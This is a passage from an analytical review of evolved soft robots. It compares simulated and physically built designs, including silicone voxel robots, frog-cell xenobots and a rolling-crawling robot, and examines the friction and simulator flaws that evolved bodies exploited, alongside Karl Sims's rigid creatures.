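The foam robot could not move on its own outside the chamber. The chamber also made its muscle unusually similar to a simulated one, because the pressure reached the whole body at once and an outside pump supplied the power. The 15% error therefore mainly measures how well the simulator handled bending, weight and friction. It is little evidence of whether a robot could carry muscles capable of the same movement.

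Cheney and colleagues later cited this build as a preliminary sign that such designs "can transfer to the real world", while Kriegman and colleagues pointed out that the behaviour transferred only with the help of a chamber. Both descriptions are accurate, but they rest on a single robot, and even a method that works only one time in five has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

### A damaged robot that changed shape but could not walk

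In their shapeshifting study, Kriegman and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot of 140 voxels, with a 6 × 6 × 3 torso and 2 × 2 × 2 legs. After evolution had tuned the timing of its muscles, the robot covered 37 to 46 cm in four seconds, or about six to eight body lengths. The researchers then cut pieces off the robot, kept the old muscle timing, and let evolution change the resting size of the remaining voxels.

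When the researchers removed all four of a robot's legs, evolution usually reshaped the torso to form new ones, although robots were scored only on distance. The reshaped robots were significantly faster than the undamaged robot. The researchers also tried to reproduce two evolved shapes in silicone, one from a robot that had lost all its legs and one from a robot that had lost three.

The physical voxels were hollow cubes 3 cm wide. The researchers connected the 44 that needed to swell most (the whole top layer and the corners just below it) to a single air inlet, and punctured the others so they could deflate freely. They rested the body on a glass dish that held its legs off the table, which reduced the effects of weight and friction but made movement difficult.

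The physical robot only partly reproduced the shapes. The top layer swelled as intended, but the outer voxels swelled more than the inner ones. This limited how much pressure the researchers could apply, and the body never reached its target shape. A version with thinner walls matched the intended curve more closely but swelled even less evenly. One shape also required a leg to slide inward and tuck under the body, but the silicone often stuck to the surface.

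When the researchers pulsed the air pressure, neither version walked. In their next paper, the silicone study, Kriegman and colleagues explained that the robot was heavy, its feet had high friction and its muscles all swelled at the same time. At 4.3 grams per voxel, the complete body would weigh about 600 grams, and it could not fully hold itself up.

This failure is almost no evidence of whether the evolved gait was sound, because the physical robot never performed it. In the simulation, every voxel swelled and shrank by half its volume five times a second, each with its own timing, but the physical robot had one air supply for all its muscles. A symmetrical body driven that way should pulse in place in the simulator too, as the solid block of eight muscle voxels did. Symmetry doesn't fully explain why the robot that kept one leg failed, since it was lopsided, but that robot was still too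 heavy and sat on a dish.

For the silicone study, the researchers halved the width of the voxels to 1.5 cm and kept the walls 1 mm thick, which cut the mass of each voxel to 1.2 grams. For a body with the same number of voxels, halving the width halves the stress that its weight puts on the walls and quadruples the stress at which a thin wall buckles, so the margin against collapse grows about eightfold. The researchers also gave separate groups of voxels their own air supply, so that a robot no longer had to inflate all its muscles at once.

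### Small robots that went the opposite way

In the silicone study, Kriegman and colleagues used an exhaustive search instead of evolution. They ranked all 6,561 small designs by simulated score and built 108, including the top 100. None of the earlier studies they surveyed had built more than 16 different bodies.

The 108 robots are less varied than they might seem. The list of 6,561 bodies counts each 90° rotation of a body as a separate entry, and counting rotated copies only once leaves 1,665. The top 100 must therefore include many robots that differ only in the direction they face.

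The researchers left 99 of the 108 unpowered and called them "sketches", a way to examine a body before a full test. They ran the other nine three times each, pumping them 90 times on a surface dusted with cornstarch to reduce friction. They tracked each robot's path and overlaid the simulated path, which lasted 23 muscle cycles.

Seven of the nine were solid cubes with different arrangements of muscle and passive voxels. The other two had five voxels each: a flat square of four with a single voxel attached to its face as a limb. The limb was the muscle in one design, and the square was the muscle in the other. These two travelled furthest both in simulation and in physical tests.

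If the simulated and physical rankings had been unrelated, the same two robots would have taken the top two places in both only once in 36 times. However, these two share a shape that none of the other seven has, so the agreement may show only that a body with a limb moves better than a cube. That is useful to know, but much less than an accurate ranking of designs. The two robots were also the best of only nine tested physically, and nobody tested whether a design ranked 3,000th in the simulator would have beaten them.

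Two of the robots also moved in the opposite direction once they were built. The simulated robot with the active limb pushed itself away from the limb, whereas the real one used the limb to pull itself forward. Similarly, the robot with the active square was pushed by the square in simulation but pulled by it in reality.

### How the distance score hid the reversal

The score did not account for direction. If a simulated robot finished 5 cm east of its starting point and the physical one finished 5 cm west, both would score 5 cm, and the simulator would appear to have made no error.

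A comparison of the two finishing points gives a very different answer. One simple measure is the distance between them, divided by the distance that the simulator predicted:

error = distance between the two finishing points / simulated distance

In the example, the finishing points are 10 cm apart and the simulated distance is 5 cm, so the error is 2. If the physical robot had not moved, the error would have been 1, so by this measure a perfect reversal is worse than not moving.

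Kriegman and colleagues noticed the reversal because they had recorded whole paths. They describe the reality gap as "rather small" when measured by net displacement and much wider when measured by velocity. The real robots also had 90 cycles and the simulated ones only 23, so a physical robot that finished as far from its start as the simulated one would have moved only about a quarter as far per cycle.

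The reversal matters little to someone who only needs a small robot to cross a table, because they can turn it around. It is a bigger problem for anyone using the simulator to explain why a body moves, or to design a larger robot from the same principles, because in the simulation the wrong part grips the floor.

### How contact area could turn a robot around

Kriegman and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from Voxelyze's friction law, which ignores contact area. They cite experiments by Majidi and colleagues in which an undulating soft robot gripped slippery surfaces with the small patch under its inflated part while its flat part slid. On stickier surfaces, the flat part gripped and the inflated part slid.

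A friction law with both effects can be written as

grip = μN + τA

Here μN is the usual friction from the load, A is the contact area, and τ is the interfacial shear strength, the sideways force per unit area needed to make the two surfaces slide.

*This illustration uses invented numbers for a crawler with two feet, not data from the study.* One foot is a muscle voxel and the other is passive. When the muscle inflates, it becomes round and touches the floor at a small spot, but it carries most of the weight. When it deflates, it lies flat and the passive foot carries most of the weight. The table uses μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2 millinewtons (mN) per square millimetre.

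| Phase | Foot | Load (mN) | Contact area (mm²) | Grip from load only (mN) | Grip from load and area (mN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating | Muscle | 40 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Inflating | Passive | 20 | 150 | 10 | 40 |
| Deflating | Muscle | 20 | 225 | 10 | 55 |
| Deflating | Passive | 40 | 150 | 20 | 50 |

Inflating the muscle pushes the crawler's feet apart and deflating it draws them together, and each time the foot with less grip slides. If friction depends only on load, the passive foot slides away during inflation and the muscle slides after it during deflation, so the crawler moves towards its passive end. If friction also depends on contact area, the muscle slides away during inflation and the passive foot follows during deflation, so the same body moves towards its muscle end.

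This matches the change from pushing in the simulated robots to pulling in the physical ones. It does not prove that friction was the cause, since other errors could also change which part of the body grips.

### Two repairs that did not work

The researchers first tried to correct the simulator by changing its settings. They ran a grid search, testing every combination of a list of values for several settings, including static and kinetic friction. No pair of friction values gave the right heading for all nine robots.

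The simulated contact with the floor might also have been too coarse, because each voxel touched it at a single point. The researchers replaced each voxel with a 3 × 3 × 3 block of smaller ones. To imitate the way silicone bulges, they lengthened the links between the central subvoxel and the one in the middle of each face. They repeated the search over friction values with these finer bodies, and again no setting matched all nine headings.

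The two-footed crawler suggests why. Doubling the friction coefficient μ doubles the grip each foot gets from its load, so the same foot still slides and the crawler still goes the same way. In the full simulator, the ratio between static and kinetic friction and the springiness of the body also matter, so some headings may well have changed during the search. But the movements were slow enough that momentum played little part, so changing the friction coefficient had limited ability to reverse a robot's direction.

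Finer voxels do not solve this. A flat voxel built from 27 pieces rests on nine of them, while a bulging one may rest on only the middle piece. The finer model therefore has roughly the right contact shape, but its friction law still does not depend on that shape.

One of the nine robots, a solid block of eight muscles, may also have made a complete match impossible. Because the block is symmetrical, its simulated version stays in place at any friction setting. If the physical block crept in some direction because of an uneven wall or an off-centre tube, no friction setting could have reproduced that direction.

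Cho and Chen (2026), in *RAFL*, ran into a similar difficulty with another soft-body problem. They fitted a simulator's stiffness and Poisson's ratio to the recorded motion of a silicone beam, then used the fitted values to predict how beams of other sizes would move. The fitted values frequently made the predictions worse. Cho and Chen explain that when the equations leave out an effect, the fitted material values compensate for it in a way that is right for one shape but wrong for another. Similarly, a friction coefficient that makes one robot turn the right way could give wrong predictions for the other eight.

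They added a small neural network that corrects the acceleration of each piece of material. Because the network uses only local stretching and motion, it can be applied to new shapes, and it improved predictions for shapes outside its training data. But the beams were clamped and swung under gravity, so the result does not show that this approach can correct friction against a floor.

### Other possible causes

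Friction is the most plausible explanation for the reversal, but the simulated and physical robots differed in other ways as well.

One difference between the simulated and physical robots was stiffness. The physical robots were cast in the silicone Dragon Skin 10 Fast, and Cho and Chen give a Young's modulus of 215 kilopascals for Dragon Skin 10. The simulated voxels had a modulus of 10,000 kilopascals, about 47 times higher, and they were solid, while the physical cubes were hollow. A soft body sags and spreads its weight differently from a stiff one, which could change which part of it grips.

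Each physical robot also trailed an air tube made from a harder rubber than the robot itself. The two best designs weighed only about 6 grams, so a small tug or the weight of a connector could have affected their movement. Added weight changed the direction of another soft robot, described in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024). That robot stopped moving when the researchers removed one of its muscles, then moved backwards when they put a 9-gram weight on its front.

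*Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* lists pneumatic polymer chambers among the manufacturing advances that are narrowing the reality gap. The silicone study supports this for construction, since the researchers could make more than a hundred bodies by hand with simple tools. But it also shows that a well-made robot can still move the wrong way if the simulator uses the wrong friction law.

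### Are the reversed gaits exploits?

One reason to call them exploits is that the researchers ranked the designs and built the best. They did not breed the designs, but ranking alone favours those whose simulation errors happen to raise their scores. If errors in the simulated distance varied as much between designs as the true distances did, and the two were unrelated, then on average half of the top designs' lead over the others would be error. An evolutionary search could make these errors larger by breeding from those designs.

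The simulated gait also depended on the questionable physics. If the contact-area explanation is right, the winning push could happen only on a floor where grip did not depend on contact area. The researchers saw the physical robot cross a real surface, but they did not see it use the strategy that had put it at the top of the ranking.

One strong objection is that a wrong friction law can produce wrong predictions without any selection. If an engineer designed a single crawler by hand, Voxelyze could still predict the wrong direction for it. The reversal would therefore be expected whether or not the search had selected for it.

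The other objection is that the two designs still went furthest of the nine on the physical surface. If their advantage had come from exploiting a flaw in the simulation, it should have disappeared there. The advantage that carried over seems to come from having a lopsided body with a limb, which produces movement under either kind of friction, although not in the same direction.

The second objection is decisive for now, because the reversed robots are failed transfers and nobody has shown that they are exploits. Kriegman and colleagues mention exploitation only as a risk for future searches. They plan to evaluate designs in noisy conditions with imperfect muscles, so that designs relying on unrealistic properties of the simulator do not score well.

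That precaution would help against gaits that need exact conditions, such as bounces that depend on perfect timing, but it may do little about a friction law that is wrong in the same way every time. In the two-footed example, even if μ were redrawn between 0.1 and 1 for every trial, the simulated crawler would still travel towards its passive end whenever friction depended on load alone. The gait would therefore pass the noise test but reverse direction once built.

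### Tests that would separate the two explanations

Adding contact area to the friction law and rerunning the same designs would directly test whether the two winners were exploits. If they stopped moving or dropped to the middle of the ranking, their original scores would have depended on the flaw. If they travelled about as far but in the opposite direction, the simulator would have mispredicted the direction of a sound design. The bench results make this second outcome more likely.

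A simulation that adds the correct friction law would also need realistic masses. Otherwise someone could see no change and wrongly reject the explanation. With τ from the example, a flat foot 1 cm wide gets 20 millinewtons of grip from its area. The load adds only about 6 millinewtons for a voxel of 1.2 grams, but at the 1 kg that each simulated voxel probably weighed, it would add 4,900 millinewtons and the area would hardly matter. Realistic masses require much shorter time steps, but a few designs could still be simulated this way.

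An easier way to check the friction explanation is to test the robots on a different surface instead of changing the simulator. Kriegman and colleagues were already investigating other surfaces. If the two robots reversed direction on a surface that gripped silicone less, and nothing else had changed, friction would be the likely cause and the tubes and stiffness less likely.

Neither experiment measures how much selection contributed to the errors. To find out, researchers would need to build randomly chosen designs as well as top-ranked ones and compare the errors in the two groups. The materials and equipment for fifty robots cost $622, or about $12 each, so a small laboratory could afford to build fifty of each. Designs that barely move have no meaningful heading, so the random group should include only designs that travel at least, say, one voxel width in simulation.

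If reversals were equally common among the top designs and the random ones, the friction law's errors would be affecting both groups alike. If 60% of the top designs reversed but only 30% of the random ones did, selection would be favouring bodies that the simulator gets wrong, since chance would seldom produce so large a gap between groups of fifty. The nine robots already tested cannot settle this, because the researchers did not choose them at random and seven were variations on the same cube.

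## Which evolved soft designs worked once built, and why?

The clearest successes so far are made of living frog cells. Researchers evolved two kinds of body in simulation and cut them from frog tissue, and both behaved roughly as predicted. Two hand-designed gaits also worked on an air-powered robot that switches between rolling and crawling, but at a quarter of the predicted speed or less. The best slope-climbing method found by automated search failed completely on that robot. Several crawling robots designed in a more exact simulator worked without adjustment.

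### Frog cells that crawled the predicted way

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved bodies from muscle voxels and passive voxels, then built one design, now known as a xenobot, from embryonic cells of the African clawed frog. They used heart cells as the muscle, because these beat without nerves or wires, and skin cells as the passive tissue. Kriegman told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, that the pulsing heart tissue creates "volumetric actuation" and pushes off the floor of the dish, much as a muscle voxel does in a simulator.

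In the first round, the researchers simulated bodies on dry land and let evolution tune the timing of the muscles. The best designs bounded, spending an average of 47% of the gait cycle entirely off the ground. But the living organisms sink in their dish, and part of their underside always stayed on the bottom.

For the second round, the researchers simulated an underwater floor by reducing gravity to imitate buoyancy and adding drag to every voxel face on the body's surface. Every muscle beat twice per second, with a random delay for each position in the body. All descendants of a design inherited the same delays, and mutations could only add or remove voxels and switch them between muscle and passive tissue. The new designs touched the ground for 93.3% of each trial, compared with 52.7% in the first round.

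Evolution therefore had to find shapes that turn badly coordinated pulses into movement in one direction. But a lineage could still adapt to the particular delays it inherited, so the researchers tested for that afterwards. They ran the search 100 times from different random populations and put the best design from each run through two filters.

The robustness filter randomly shifted each muscle's delay, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds in a beat lasting 0.5 seconds, and ranked the designs by how well they still moved on average. The build filter then rejected shapes that frog tissue could not hold. Developing tissue closes small gaps, so only notches at least 100 micrometres wide (12% of the body's length) lasted. The filter also rejected bodies that were more than half muscle, partly because muscle uses up an organism's limited energy faster.

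To build the chosen design, the researchers placed heart tissue between two layers of skin tissue, let them heal together for an hour, and carved the joined tissue with forceps and a cautery wire 13 micrometres thick. They also suppressed the cilia, tiny beating hairs that let the organisms swim, so that only the muscle could move them.

The researchers built six copies of the design. They simulated the design 25 times for one minute, with different random muscle timing each time, and ran the six organisms in a dish 27 times in total, for ten minutes each. The organisms moved in the predicted direction, and the researchers put the probability of so good a match by chance below 1%. They then turned the design upside down in simulation and in the dish, where they ran the inverted organisms 22 times. The inverted design travelled significantly less far in both.

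Turning the body over is a good control because it leaves the cells, the weight and the dish unchanged. If a current had carried the organisms along, or if any lump of twitching heart tissue could crawl, the inverted bodies should have gone about as far. But the control does not show that this body was better than the search's other 99 winners. The 27 runs came from copies of one shape, and the researchers claim a successful transfer only "for at least one design". They compared heading and the effect of inversion, which gives little evidence about whether the simulator predicted the right speed.

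In the simulation, the heart cells beat at random times, but the real cells synchronised on their own, which helped the organisms move.

### A hole that could serve as a pouch

Some bodies that evolved to travel far had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag in the simulated water. The researchers saw that the hole could also hold an object. In another round of evolution, they required every body to have a pouch and scored each one by how far it carried an object. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly.

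The hole is a valid surprise, but so far mainly in simulation. The researchers shaped living tissue with a hole through it but gave it no muscle, so they could not test whether the hole reduces drag or helps carry objects. The simulated drag reduction also depends on a simple drag formula, like the one that led Corucci and colleagues' swimmers to evolve into open tubes.

Two other unplanned behaviours appeared both in simulation and in the dish. When two organisms collided, they often stuck together, circled each other for several turns and then separated. Groups also pushed loose particles into piles.

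### A C-shape that kept the copies coming

The pile-making led to *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), in which Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells. This time they left the cilia in place, so the organisms swam.

Researchers put 12 organisms in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. The swimmers swept some of the cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could grow into a new swimmer within five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. The parents naturally form spheres of about 3,000 cells, and the offspring of spheres became smaller each round until they could no longer swim. The spheres copied themselves for one round in four of five trials and for two rounds in the fifth. Loose cells without parents produced no offspring.

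To find a better parent shape, the researchers simulated nine copies of each candidate in a dish. They scored each candidate by the number of rounds of copying before it stopped, plus a fraction for how close the swarm had come to one more round. Without the fraction, every shape that failed in the first round would score zero, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing among them. In one run, the successful lineage began with a sphere whose largest pile reached 74% of the size needed for another round. Its descendants became rings and then C-shapes, which collect cells in their openings.

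The researchers ran this search 49 times, starting each run with a population of 16. The University of Vermont said the algorithm could test "billions of body shapes", which probably refers to the range of possible shapes rather than the number simulated. At 16 shapes per generation, each run would have needed more than a million generations for the total to reach one billion.

They then carved the C-shape, the best design they could manufacture, and ran three trials with swarms of 12. The C-shapes averaged three rounds and reached four at most, while the spheres averaged 1.2. Only one trial ended before the third round, because the researchers stopped it early after a fungal infection, so the three trials must have reached two, three and four rounds.

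If shape made no difference, the C-shapes would do this well by chance about 4% of the time, because only 2 of the 56 ways to pick three trials out of eight give a total of nine rounds. The experiment was very small, but this is reasonable evidence that shape mattered, and the infection probably lowered the C-shapes' total. The researchers describe the gain as a 250% increase, but 3 is 2.5 times 1.2, which is an increase of 150%.

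C-shaped parents still produced spherical offspring, but larger ones. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring strongly predicted how many rounds of replication followed. The evolved shape therefore gave the process a bigger start, as the simulation had predicted, but later generations declined as before.

### A robot that rolls and crawls

The robot in *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* is a cylinder when its inner bladder is full and a flat sheet when the bladder is empty. Eight smaller bladders on the outside push against the ground, and a foot at each end can switch between more and less grip. The researchers used Voxelyze to search for the best inner pressure, angle to the slope and order for inflating the outer bladders. Their six main experiments took 72,000 trials at about 2.5 minutes each, or 3,000 hours of processor time.

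The bladders inflated slowly, with a pause after each step so that the body could settle. This left evolved designs little chance to benefit from bouncing or vibration, but they could still benefit from friction.

On flat ground, the search found a rolling gait with a top speed of 0.229 body lengths per second. On the slope, its best result was a half-inflated body that shuffled uphill at an angle, at 0.042 body lengths per second. The physical robot rocked in place when the researchers tried the shuffle on it.

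The researchers concluded that some of the simulated robots had exploited inaccuracies in the simulator's settings, such as those for friction. The friction settings support this conclusion. The simulated robot could switch the friction coefficient of its outer voxels between 0.0001 and 2, a ratio of 20,000, while the coefficient of the real feet on wood switched between 0.56 and 0.70, a ratio of 1.25. A simulated foot in its slippery state slides with almost no resistance while another part of the body grips. With equal loads, a real foot in its slippery state still resists with 80% of the force that the gripping foot can provide, and the remaining 20% also has to overcome gravity.

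This is the best evidence of a friction exploit in a soft robot that researchers also physically built. Rerunning the same shuffle with realistic friction would confirm it. The researchers did vary simulated friction for their crawling gait, which became ineffective when the two grips were too similar. This matched the physical robot's failure on gravel.

The gaits that worked on the physical robot were designed by hand in the simulator. In the rolling gait, the trailing bladder tips the cylinder forward and the others inflate in turn. In the crawling gait, the flat body arches and flattens like an inchworm. Because the real bladders inflated at different speeds, a person controlled the timing manually. The search had found similar movements, so it had correctly matched the type of gait to the surface, but the robot did not run the evolved controllers.

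The hand-designed gaits were also competitive in simulation. The hand-designed crawl climbed at 0.065 body lengths per second, faster than anything the search found. The hand-designed roll on flat ground and crawl uphill would together average 0.134, compared with 0.136 for the search's best pair, which included the shuffle that did not transfer.

The physical robot rolled at 0.05 body lengths per second, about a quarter of the 0.203 predicted for the hand-designed roll. It crawled at 0.01 on flat wood, about a ninth of the predicted 0.093, and at 0.008 on slopes of up to about 14°. Early prototypes without the special feet only curled and flattened in place.

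A second search, with a faster version of the simulator, predicted that the robot should change from rolling to crawling at a slope of about 2.5°. The boundary was less clear for the physical robot. When inflated almost to breaking point, it could roll up slopes of about 9°, but after a few cycles its bladders burst and it rolled back down.

### Making an accurate simulator faster

Voxelyze gives up some accuracy to gain speed. In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022) instead started with finite element analysis, the more accurate engineering method, and used model order reduction to make it fast enough for a search.

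A soft body can deform in countless ways but mostly uses a few. A model that tracks 10,000 points in three dimensions has to solve for 30,000 numbers. If nearly all the robot's movements in a handful of detailed simulations are mixtures of 30 basic patterns of bending and stretching, the model can solve for 30 instead.

Schaff and colleagues optimised bodies and controllers together through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They built several of the crawling robots and ran them with the controllers from the simulation, without retuning. They report that the designs transferred successfully, which is a broader test than a single build. A reduced model is accurate only for movements similar to those it was prepared on. A search that finds a very odd gait may leave that range, where it would be most likely to exploit the model's errors.

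Some newer simulators are differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change in a design would change its score. A program can then improve the design directly, with far less guessing than random mutation needs. The robot in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* that went backwards under a 9-gram weight came from this line of work. Better search does not correct the simulated physics, so it can raise a design's score through an error in how the simulator models the floor as well as through a sound gait.

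### Optimal in the simulator

*Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) presents an algorithm called MISCO and a mathematical proof about it. Its experiments ran in Evolution Gym and produced no physical robot. The proof cannot ensure real-world reliability, although the paper describes it as "largely ensuring reliability for real-world deployment".

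MISCO uses a neural network that gives every possible body some probability of being the next proposal. After each generation, it moves towards the bodies that scored well. The proof approximates this update as

p(new) = (1 − α) × p(old) + α × C

Here p is the probability of proposing a given body, C is that body's share of the selected designs, and α is the size of the update. If α shrinks at the right rate, no body's probability falls to zero too quickly, so the algorithm is certain to propose an optimal body eventually, given infinitely many generations. An optimal body then stays among the selected designs, so the probability gradually moves to the optimal bodies.

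The theorem applies to an endless search, but the real runs stopped after 1,000 designs (40 generations of 25), a tiny fraction of the possible bodies. MISCO's main version had the best average result on five of eight tasks. A rival method did better on the other three, so at least some of MISCO's runs had not found an optimal body when they stopped.

A second theorem concerns speed. It assumes that in every generation the algorithm has at least some fixed chance, however small, of closing a given fraction of the gap to the optimum. If that chance were one in ten billion, halving the gap could take about seven billion generations.

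Even an infinite search would only find the body with the highest score in the simulator. If body A scores 10 in simulation and 4 on a real floor, while body B scores 9 and 8, the theorem guarantees that the search will eventually find A. If an error in the simulated contact forces lets a vibrating body outscore every body that walks without exploiting it, the search will eventually settle on the vibrating body or on one that scores just as well.

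### Building candidates during the search

If the simulator is the problem, researchers can replace some simulated trials with physical ones. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (Howison, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) reviews projects that do this. In one series, a "mother robot" automatically builds different robots and tests how well they move. In another project, researchers used a laser cutter and a robot arm to make paper shapes, each in under 10 seconds.

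The main drawback of physical testing is the time it takes, and even automated projects test far fewer robots than a simulator can. Physical searches must therefore get more information from each trial.

Bayesian optimisation can be used to choose which design to build next. It uses the results so far to predict the score of every untested design and the uncertainty of each prediction. In an invented example, hopping robots with legs of 20, 40 and 60 mm travel 5, 9 and 6 cm. The program might predict 9 ± 1 cm for 45 mm legs and 5 ± 6 cm for 90 mm legs. A simple rule is to add the uncertainty to each prediction and build the design with the highest total, which here is the 90 mm robot, with 11 cm compared with 10 cm for the 45 mm robot. If it does badly, the uncertainty shrinks and the search returns to legs of around 45 mm. Howison and colleagues describe a study that optimised a robot's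 legs and control in this way, building and testing physical robots one after another, and got better results than a human designer.

Researchers can also keep the simulator and use physical trials to learn where it is wrong. In the transferability approach, they build a few designs, measure how much each one's behaviour differs from its simulation, and use the results to estimate the error for unbuilt designs. The search then favours designs with a high simulated score and a small expected error. In the silicone study, even two or three early builds might have revealed that some robots moved in the opposite direction to their simulations.

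A robot evolved on a real table cannot exploit flaws in a simulated floor, but it can still exploit the scoring, for example by rolling down a half-degree slope in the table. The winner is also only the best robot for that table and that batch of silicone.

Howison and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from a "fabrication gap", the difference between a design and the object built from it. The frog-cell project's noise filter addresses the reality gap, and its build filter addresses the fabrication gap.

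### What the successful builds had in common

| Design | What researchers built | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog-cell crawler | One design, six copies | A particular heading, and less distance upside down | Both confirmed |
| C-shaped frog-cell parents | One shape, in swarms of 12 | More rounds of copying than spheres | 3 on average, against 1.2 |
| Hand-designed roll, flat ground | One robot | 0.203 body lengths per second | 0.05 |
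| Hand-designed crawl, flat ground | The same robot | 0.093 body lengths per second | 0.01 |
| Searched shuffle, uphill | The same robot | 0.042 body lengths per second | Rocked in place |
| Crawlers of Schaff and colleagues | Several robots | Effective crawling | Worked without retuning |

The frog-cell crawler and the shape-changing robot both used slow gaits that kept them on the ground, which avoids the errors that come from hard landings and precise timing. But the uphill shuffle and the reversed silicone robots were also slow and still failed, and friction was the proven or likely cause in each case.

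It is therefore a little surprising that the frog-cell crawler moved in the predicted direction. Howison and colleagues list the frog-cell robots as an example of work with Voxelyze, the engine that mispredicted the silicone robots. The prediction may have held because the organisms crawled on a wet gel, where contact area may affect grip less than it does for silicone on a bench. It may also have been luck, since only one frog-cell design had its heading tested, a much easier test than the one with nine silicone designs.

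Feedback from physical tests probably helped as well. The frog-cell team changed its simulation after seeing that real tissue could not move by bounding, and the shape-changing team adjusted pressures, stiffness and friction after trying prototypes. The silicone researchers also tried to correct their simulator, but its settings could not reproduce the effect they suspected, and feedback only works if the simulator can represent the missing effect.

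The effect of noise is harder to assess. Kriegman and colleagues cite earlier work in which designs that withstood noise in simulation were more likely to work when built. But they changed the gravity, drag and muscle timing together between their two rounds, then added the filter, so their results don't isolate the effect of noise. Repeating the second round with only one of these changes at a time, and building the winners, would separate the effects.

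The successful designs also had to meet easier standards than matching the simulation exactly. The frog-cell crawler had to go in the right direction, the C-shapes had to outlast spheres, and the shape-changing robot had to move at all in each of its two shapes. If the shape-changing robot had needed to come within 15% of its predicted performance, as the foam robot did, it would have failed on both surfaces.

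Success rates are also hard to judge because papers seldom list the designs that researchers built and dropped. If each build had a 20% chance of working, a team that tried five would have a 67% chance of at least one success, and a reader who saw only the success would think the method reliable. The account of the shape-changing robot is unusually open because it includes the shuffle that failed. Without it, readers would have seen a robot that worked in both environments and not known that the search's best solution for the slope had depended on unrealistic physics.

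## How does the soft-body record compare with the rigid-body one?

Rigid-bodied creatures exploited flaws in their simulators and scoring long before voxel robots did. Faulty contact handling and time steps too long for the simulated movement are recurring causes in both records. Soft-body simulators have additional weaknesses, chiefly floors that bodies can sink into and time steps that can depend on the body. Physical robots of both kinds have also fallen well short of the distances they covered in simulation, and in both cases the builders suspected friction was the cause.

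### The rigid cases

Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks and scored the walkers by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. At first they grew tall and stiff and simply fell over, and some somersaulted to get further. Some of his swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, because the twitching gained energy from errors in the simulator's integration. Some of his jumpers knocked the corners of two body parts together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air.

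*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* records these cases and two more from Peter Krcah, who evolved creatures to jump on a different platform. Krcah first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and sometimes got a tall tower that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the floor and fell head first, which swung the foot high, and the scores rose nearly tenfold. If Krcah had scored whichever block was lowest at each moment, the pole would have gained little, because its head is near the floor by the time its foot is in the air.

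In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. Some of their creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any real travel. The table compares the rigid and soft cases. "Probable" means that nobody has traced the behaviour to a specific fault and corrected it.

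| Creatures | Behaviour | Flaw used | Part responsible | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid: Sims's walkers | Grew tall and fell over | Starting height turned into speed | Score | Bodies settle before scoring |
| Rigid: Sims's swimmers | Twitched small parts | Integration errors added energy | Time integration | Patched simulator |
| Rigid: Sims's jumpers | Knocked two corners together and shot upwards | Collision error gave a huge push | Contact code | Patched simulator |
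| Rigid: Krcah's towers | Stood still | Height counted without a jump | Score | New height measure |
| Rigid: Krcah's poles | Fell head first and swung the foot up | Only the block that began lowest counted | Score | None reported |
| Rigid: Taylor and Massey's folded creatures | Unfolded in one direction | A shift of the centre of mass counted as travel | Score | Tried other distance measures |
| Soft: vibrating voxel robots | Slid by vibrating | Floor returned more energy than it took | Time step and contact code | More damping, larger minimum body, new time-step calculation |
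| Soft: two-dimensional worms (probable) | Vibrated at high frequency | Muscles responded instantly | Muscle model | None reported |
| Soft: uphill shuffle (probable) | Crept up a slope at an angle | Feet could switch to almost no friction | Friction settings | None reported |
| Soft: softest land robots | Sprawled under gravity | Flattening moved the centre of mass | Score | None; the researchers counted it as a failure to walk |

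Robots exploited the score in four of the six rigid-body cases and in one of the four soft-body cases, where they gained very little. Soft-robot researchers started later and could use Sims's precautions. A voxel grid also limits how tall a body can grow, which removes most of the advantage of towers and poles.

### Energy that no muscle supplied

Sims's swimmers and jumpers and the vibrating voxel robots all got energy to move from errors in the simulator. In each case the researchers fixed the simulator and kept the goal, which was sound.

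The published accounts don't give the equations behind the twitching swimmers, but drag in water is one way a long time step could have propelled them. Sims made the drag on a surface proportional to its speed. Over one Euler step of length dt, a part of mass m with drag constant c therefore goes from speed v to

v × (1 − c × dt/m)

If c × dt/m is 0.1, the part loses a tenth of its speed in one step, roughly as it should. If it is 2.5, the part ends the step moving backwards at 1.5 times its original speed, with 2.25 times its original kinetic energy. Drag grows with a part's area and mass with its volume, so halving all of a part's dimensions doubles c × dt/m. Small parts would be the first to gain energy this way, which fits the creatures' behaviour.

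The voxel robots also profited from being small, though for a different reason: their simulator gave small bodies longer time steps.

Sims's published simulator estimated its own error and shortened the time step when the error grew. If a collision would have pushed a body too deep into the floor, it went back and took a shorter step. Taylor and Massey used a commercial engine with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, and some of their creatures moved so violently that their body parts flew off. They counted the engine's warnings for each creature, checked for extreme speeds, and aborted any trial that looked unstable. They do not report that these bodies scored well, so the explosions were simulator failures but not known exploits. However, they expected evolution to run into such weaknesses in almost any engine.

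Contact code has also failed in a setting where bodies don't evolve. In the video game NERO, software robots evolve their behaviour during play. During development, the team found that robots could walk up walls by wiggling in a certain way. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine, which the team fixed.

### What soft bodies add

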